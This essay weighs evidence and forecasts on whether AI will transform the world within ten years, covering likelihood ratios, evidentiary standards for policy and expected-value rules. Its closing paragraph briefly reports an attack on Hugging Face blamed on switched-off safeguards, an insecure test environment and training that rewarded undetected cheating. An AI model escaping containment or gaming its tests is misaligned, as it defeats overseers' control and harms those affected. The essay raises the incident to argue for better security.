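Economic evidence bears most directly on whether AI will transform the world, and so far there is little of it. Revenue growth is the most impressive part. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

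This apparent acceleration can occur even if neither of the two main companies is growing at a faster rate than before. OpenAI has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises towards Anthropic's as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total.

By July 2026 the two companies were earning $100 billion at an annual rate, only about a tenth of one per cent of world output. That figure would reach $6.4 trillion by July 2028 if it grew 8-fold a year, or about $1 trillion if it grew 3.2-fold, the rate of 2024. Within a few years, either growth will slow sharply or AI will account for a noticeable part of the world economy. Even a noticeable share would not prove a transformation, since customers may be buying AI instead of something else.

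At the end of 2025, AI was assisting with fewer than 6% of work tasks, and it has not yet had a large effect on output or employment.

Revenue this high might have had a 60% chance if a transformation was coming within ten years and a 40% chance if it wasn't, a ratio of 1.5. For an economy that still looks ordinary, the chances might have been 85% and 95%, a ratio of about 0.9. Multiplying the two ratios again gives about 1.3.

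### The believers' answer

Believers reply that sceptics are looking at old models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies have more powerful systems than they sell, and run them with vastly more computing power than customers can afford. On his reading, the acceleration at Anthropic shows up only when unreleased models are included. Sceptics who test only released models will therefore always be some months behind.

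They also think sceptics underestimate how soon AI could go from assisting researchers to doing the research itself. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If they are right, the lack of economic effects in 2026 should change forecasters' estimates very little, because the systems that would cause those effects don't exist yet.

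This is a strong reply to anyone who treats AI's present weaknesses as permanent. But the automation data cover only a few months, and the last tasks to be automated may well be those that need the judgement that METR found AI lacks. Believers also have much less evidence about what happens outside the laboratory. A company can replace its research methods in months if its staff want to, but hospitals and governments have never changed that fast.

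### What the evidence does to different starting points

The likelihood ratios so far compare believers with responsible sceptics. But a forecaster who starts at 2.6% must divide the other 97.4% among all the alternatives, including that AI soon stalls. The recent evidence would be very unlikely if AI were stalling, so it can raise the probability of transformative AI by more than those modest ratios suggest.

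The table below divides the possibilities into three. The 2.6% comes from counting years of AI research, and the other inputs are invented for illustration.

| What happens in the next ten years | Probability before the evidence | Chance of the evidence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the world | 2.6% | 50% | 19% |
| AI improves fast but changes the world slowly | 20% | 20% | 58% |
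| AI progress stalls | 77.4% | 2% | 23% |

The probability of transformation rises to 19%, an overall likelihood ratio of about 9. But the responsible sceptics' view gains more percentage points and is now the most likely of the three. Suppose instead that the forecaster had expected fast progress from the beginning and had given the responsible sceptics' view 80% rather than 20%. Because she was already right about AI's progress, the same evidence would give her less reason to change her mind about its effects, and she would finish at only 7% for transformation, a likelihood ratio of 3.

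The next table, also illustrative, gives the probability of transformative AI in the next ten years for a wider range of readers. It uses the unrounded starting figures.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 2.6% | 7.5% | 21% | 45% |
| 12.3% | 30% | 58% | 81% |

Which row a reader should use depends on how hard the task looked to them before the 2025 and 2026 evidence. A starting probability of 0.1% suits a reader who thinks several separate breakthroughs are missing. Starting at 12.3% means accepting Laplace's rule, which gave answers that were far too optimistic in the field's early years. The two higher figures are for AGI itself, so a reader who expects a long delay between AGI and its effects should start lower.

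The columns reflect disagreements about the evidence. A reader who expected AI to improve quickly anyway, or who thinks METR has overestimated the acceleration, has reason to use a ratio near 3 or lower. A reader who thought AI would probably stall has reason to use one nearer 10. A ratio of 30 is possible only if the evidence had at most a 3.3% chance of appearing when no transformation was coming. That is hard to defend, since responsible sceptics expected much of the evidence. For someone who starts at 2.6%, the most reasonable results are therefore between about 7.5% and 21%.

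Readers who had already raised their estimate because of earlier systems such as GPT-4 should start from that higher estimate. They will also have largely stopped expecting AI to stall, so they should use a ratio near 3.

### Mistakes in combining the evidence

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose the data on Anthropic's acceleration have a likelihood ratio of 3, which takes a forecaster from 2.6% to 7.5%. She then hears that an Anthropic founder agrees with METR and that a well-known forecaster has moved his dates earlier. If she gives each statement another ratio of 3, she reaches 42%. But the founder was looking at the same data, and the well-known forecaster was reacting to METR's report. If neither has other evidence, she should stay at 7.5%. The statements deserve extra weight only for the information they add, such as a founder's knowledge of the evidence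 that Anthropic redacted.

Sceptics more often make the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of steps as if the steps were independent. Suppose someone gives recursive self-improvement a 40% chance, rapid superintelligence 25% and rapid transformation 20%, and multiplies them to get 2%. If superintelligence would come only through recursive self-improvement, the 25% already includes that step, so the chance of both is 25%, not 10%. If superintelligence would then rapidly transform the world 60% of the time, the whole chain has a 15% chance, which is more than seven times the first answer even though the individual estimates haven't changed.

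Believers are more likely to treat faster AI research as proof that the world is about to change. Suppose a forecaster gives recursive self-improvement a 20% chance. She thinks the world would be transformed within ten years in 10% of the cases where it happens and 0.75% of the cases where it doesn't, so her probability of transformation is 2.6%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of recursive self-improvement raises her probability of it from 20% to 43%, but her probability of transformation only to 4.7%. Even if she became certain of recursive self-improvement, her probability of transformation would reach only 10%. To go higher, she would need evidence that factories, hospitals and governments will change much faster than they have before, or that AI can transform the world even if they don't.

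## How much evidence is enough to believe, and how much to act

Two reasonable forecasters could end 2026 with probabilities of 7.5% and 21% for transformative AI within ten years. Neither figure would meet a scientific journal's standard for an established result, but either might justify government spending. Someone who says there "isn't enough evidence" for near-term transformative AI therefore needs to specify what the evidence is insufficient for, such as believing the claim or preparing for it.

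### Why courts and scientists ignore some good evidence

A degree of belief should reflect everything a person knows, but courts deliberately exclude some evidence. Suppose people are more likely to spread a rumour about where a defendant was on the night of the crime if the defendant is guilty. The rumour is then evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio above 1, but a judge may still keep the jury from hearing it.

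Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that scientists have similar rules about which evidence and arguments to admit. They ask for preregistration (announcing an analysis before seeing the data), replication and peer review. Everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and it is much easier to check whether a researcher followed a procedure than whether she was honest.

People who start with very different priors can end up agreeing, but it takes a great deal of evidence. Someone who starts at 12.3% needs a likelihood ratio of about 135 to reach 95%, while someone who starts at 0.1% needs about 19,000. Scientists who want to convince both have to wait until the evidence reaches the larger ratio, long after the first person has good reason to be nearly certain.

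Scientific consensus can take decades to form. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. By Cotra's reckoning, scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus, and the United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment 94 years after his estimate. If consensus on AI took that long, a forecast about the next ten years would be useless well before it formed.

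But Arrhenius is an example chosen after everyone knew he was right. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) recalls Paul Ehrlich's false alarm about famine, after which *The Limits to Growth* supported similar fears with a computer simulation. Recht thinks the charts and numbers only made such forecasts look objective. A government that acted on every speculative calculation would have acted on Ehrlich's as well as Arrhenius's.

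AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues tried to test tools from later in the year, the experiment failed because developers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, afraid of having to do their normal work without AI.

Cotra still hopes researchers can agree on the risks in time to support serious technical standards, partly because each new model gives them so much to test. Her own example is a reason for doubt, since researchers can't settle an argument about current tools by studying ones that are already outdated.

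### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a strict standard to estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A government that imposes large costs on people owes them a justification, so any probability it relies on must come from a method that the forecaster can explain.
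2. Past cases can't provide the probability, because nothing sufficiently similar has ever happened.
3. Nobody has a tested model that could provide it.
4. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, and nobody can tell from their records whose judgement about extinction to trust.
5. Governments should therefore not base costly policies, such as restrictions on AI development, on these numbers.

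If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think officials forget to ask when the subject is AI. They add that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

For the third premise, they compare AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones should occur. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can do the same for AI, because the risk depends on technology and politics. Without a model, forecasters guess, and their guesses differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or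 less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

The fourth premise rests on a thought experiment about two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Their answers differ only for very rare events, where the difference hardly affects their scores. With the Brier score, they would need to forecast roughly a trillion events before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore almost no protection against greatly exaggerating a tiny risk.

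### Which premises apply to forecasts of dates

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and they don't claim otherwise. In a new introduction to the 2026 reissue, they write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that they object specifically to doing so for existential risk from AI. Narayanan also advises the LEAP forecasting panel.

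The first premise applies to any forecast that a government uses to justify costly restrictions. The second applies only in part, because economies have been transformed before, though rarely. The third applies almost fully. The untested models that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise are models of AGI, and they assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain.

The fourth premise is mostly false. After about fifty questions, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance to events that happen only 7% of the time would very probably score worse than one who gives 7%. But it is hard to find fifty comparable questions about transformations, and the answers would take ten years to arrive.

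Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestones are well chosen. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought success in exams couldn't even show whether AI would replace workers.

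### Replies to the argument

Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but she is more sympathetic to their conclusion than most people who share her fears. If governments relied less on science, she expects they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI. This is a good reason to keep governments' standards of evidence high in general, though it doesn't make any particular warning less likely to be true.

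An employee of Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that critics of these numbers rely on estimates too. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is itself a forecast, and words such as "negligible" are just vaguer probabilities. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine. Their estimate was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Over the same period, predictions in newspaper articles ranged from "probably won't" to "will not".

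The Ukraine forecast shows that probabilities can be useful for a single event with no obvious reference class. But the question was settled within months, and forecasters could watch the troops gather, so the forecast is poor evidence that anyone can tell a 10% risk of extinction from a 0.1% risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, while others have no such duty. A reader later asked them whether uncertainty is a problem for both sides, since policies that work well only if the risk is small are also a gamble. The footnote's position is defensible as a rule about who must persuade whom in politics, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

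Both sides could accept that a forecaster who publishes a figure like 10% should explain how they arrived at it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that most probabilities people read, such as the chance of rain, come from some well-understood procedure, so when a researcher at an AI company says "20%", listeners assume that this figure does too. Someone whose financial adviser gave their portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust would be angry to learn later that the adviser had guessed.

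The Effective Altruism Forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and applies the standards of evidence-based policy to short AGI timelines. It defines "evidence" as rigorous studies that other studies support. It accepts cheap, general preparation of the kind Finland makes to keep essential services running in any crisis, but says drastic action on AI needs much more evidence.

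A commenter answered that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that people should discount uncertain estimates without ignoring them. A forecaster can give an untested model a small weight, as she can with a rival expert's view. Excluding the model amounts to being certain it is worthless.

The author replied that the real alternative to spending money on AI is spending it on causes with solid evidence behind them. That is a fair point, since the same money can't fund both. But, as the commenter said, solid evidence that a health programme works doesn't show that it does more good than the AI project.

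### When a small probability justifies action

The simplest rule for acting under uncertainty is:

**act if probability × loss avoided > cost**

The loss avoided is the harm a measure would prevent if the event happened, which is usually much less than the total harm. The cost should include whatever else the money could have achieved.

Suppose a government is considering two ways to prepare for transformative AI arriving within ten years. The cheap one is a system that can quickly pay unemployment benefits to far more people than usual. The expensive one is a retraining programme for millions of workers. Suppose also that both measures are worthless if the transformation doesn't come.

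| | Benefit system | Retraining programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss avoided if transformative AI arrives | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Expected saving at 2% | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Expected saving at 20% | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Probability above which it is worth doing | 1% | 12.5% |

A sceptic at 2% and a believer at 20% should both want the benefit system, but only the believer should want the retraining programme. The forecasters at 7.5% and 21% should also differ on retraining, because their figures fall on either side of its 12.5% threshold. Before arguing about whose probability is right, people should check whether the answer would change what they do.

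If a measure does some good even without a transformation, a lower probability of transformation is enough to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, so the probability needed to justify them is zero. Almost everyone should support these policies, but there may not be enough of them to deal with a large danger.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the forum post quotes, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave it too late to act. For the believer at 20%, starting the retraining programme now is worth $80 billion minus $50 billion, or $30 billion. Suppose that waiting a year would reveal for certain whether the transformation is coming, but would reduce the loss avoided to $350 billion. She would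 then pay for the programme only if she needed it, so waiting would be worth 20% of $300 billion, or $60 billion. Waiting is the better choice as long as the delayed programme would still avoid a loss of more than $200 billion. In practice a year's evidence is never that conclusive, so waiting is worth less than this calculation suggests.

### When the stakes are enormous

A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* commented that a 2% chance and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, namely trying to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. By the rule above, the reader is right about any measure that would prevent a loss more than fifty times its cost, since it is worth taking at either probability.

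But the same reasoning works for much smaller probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so it would seem to justify any measure that removed the risk and lost fewer lives than that. If the loss includes everyone who might ever have been born, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify such a measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite.

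One answer to the objection is that the loss avoided depends on whether the measure works. Someone who proposes to ban powerful open models needs evidence that the ban would reduce the risk, and may have less evidence for that than for the danger. This requirement rules out many bad proposals, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because when the stakes are large enough, even a tiny reduction in risk has enormous expected value.

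A better answer is that very improbable stories come in opposing pairs. A ban on advanced AI might prevent extinction, or it might prevent the invention that would have saved humanity from a plague. If each has a chance of around one in a billion, and nobody can say which is more likely, the huge stakes give no reason to favor or oppose the ban. Pascal's critics made a similar point when they argued that a god might punish belief instead of rewarding it.

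People could also ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. That would stop the argument, but the limit would be arbitrary, and someone could get around it by dividing one danger into many, each with a probability below the limit.

None of these answers is a reason to ignore a 10% risk. Pascal's wager is suspicious because it depends entirely on the size of the stake, whereas a 10% chance of disaster would justify serious precautions even if the stake were ordinary. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. The real dispute is whether anyone has good grounds for estimating 10%, which doesn't depend on how large the loss would be.

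### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers a case from 1942 as a model for handling claims about AI. Physicists planning the first atomic bomb wondered whether it could set the air on fire and kill everyone. They worked out whether this could happen, rather than dismissing the idea or abandoning the project.

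Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender* tells the story in more detail. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that released enough energy to keep the reaction going, it would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Hot air always loses more energy by radiation than it could gain from fusion, so the reaction would stop before it spread.

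According to an account published in 1959, Compton had set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Bethe later called the figure nonsense and said ignition was impossible. The newspaper concludes that a true calculation gives a yes or no, never a frightening percentage.

It can still make sense to put a percentage on the risk of a disaster after a proof of safety, because the proof can be wrong. A 1946 report by Edward Teller and two colleagues found that no temperature could ignite the air, but conceded a remote possibility that it might burn in some other way. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's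 crew later died. If a careful proof of safety has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, and such an error would leave a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, the remaining risk is one in 100,000.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because the physicists could calculate the answer. They knew which nuclei had to react, and they could compare the energy gained with the energy lost. No equation gives the speed at which hospitals will adopt AI, or what a more capable system will do if its training has gone wrong. Homeland Security Newswire rightly replies that the discipline of investigating a danger carries over to any technology, but the physicists' certainty does not carry over to AI. Critics who require a proof like Bethe's before taking any precaution, and campaigners who require one before anyone trains another model, are therefore setting a standard that can't be met.

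The article also reverses the burden of proof. In 1942 the people building the bomb had to satisfy themselves that it was safe before they tested it. The article uses their example to demand extraordinary evidence from people who warn about AI, but someone could just as easily use it to demand evidence of safety from AI companies.

People can examine each step by which AI might cause a disaster, whereas nobody could test the bomb by setting fire to a small part of the atmosphere. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends this instead of arguing about headline probabilities. It traces the attack on Hugging Face to impossible tasks, switched-off safeguards, a badly secured test environment and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. Securing test environments properly costs little compared with the damage an escape can do, so it is worth doing whether the probability of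 disaster is 2% or 20%.
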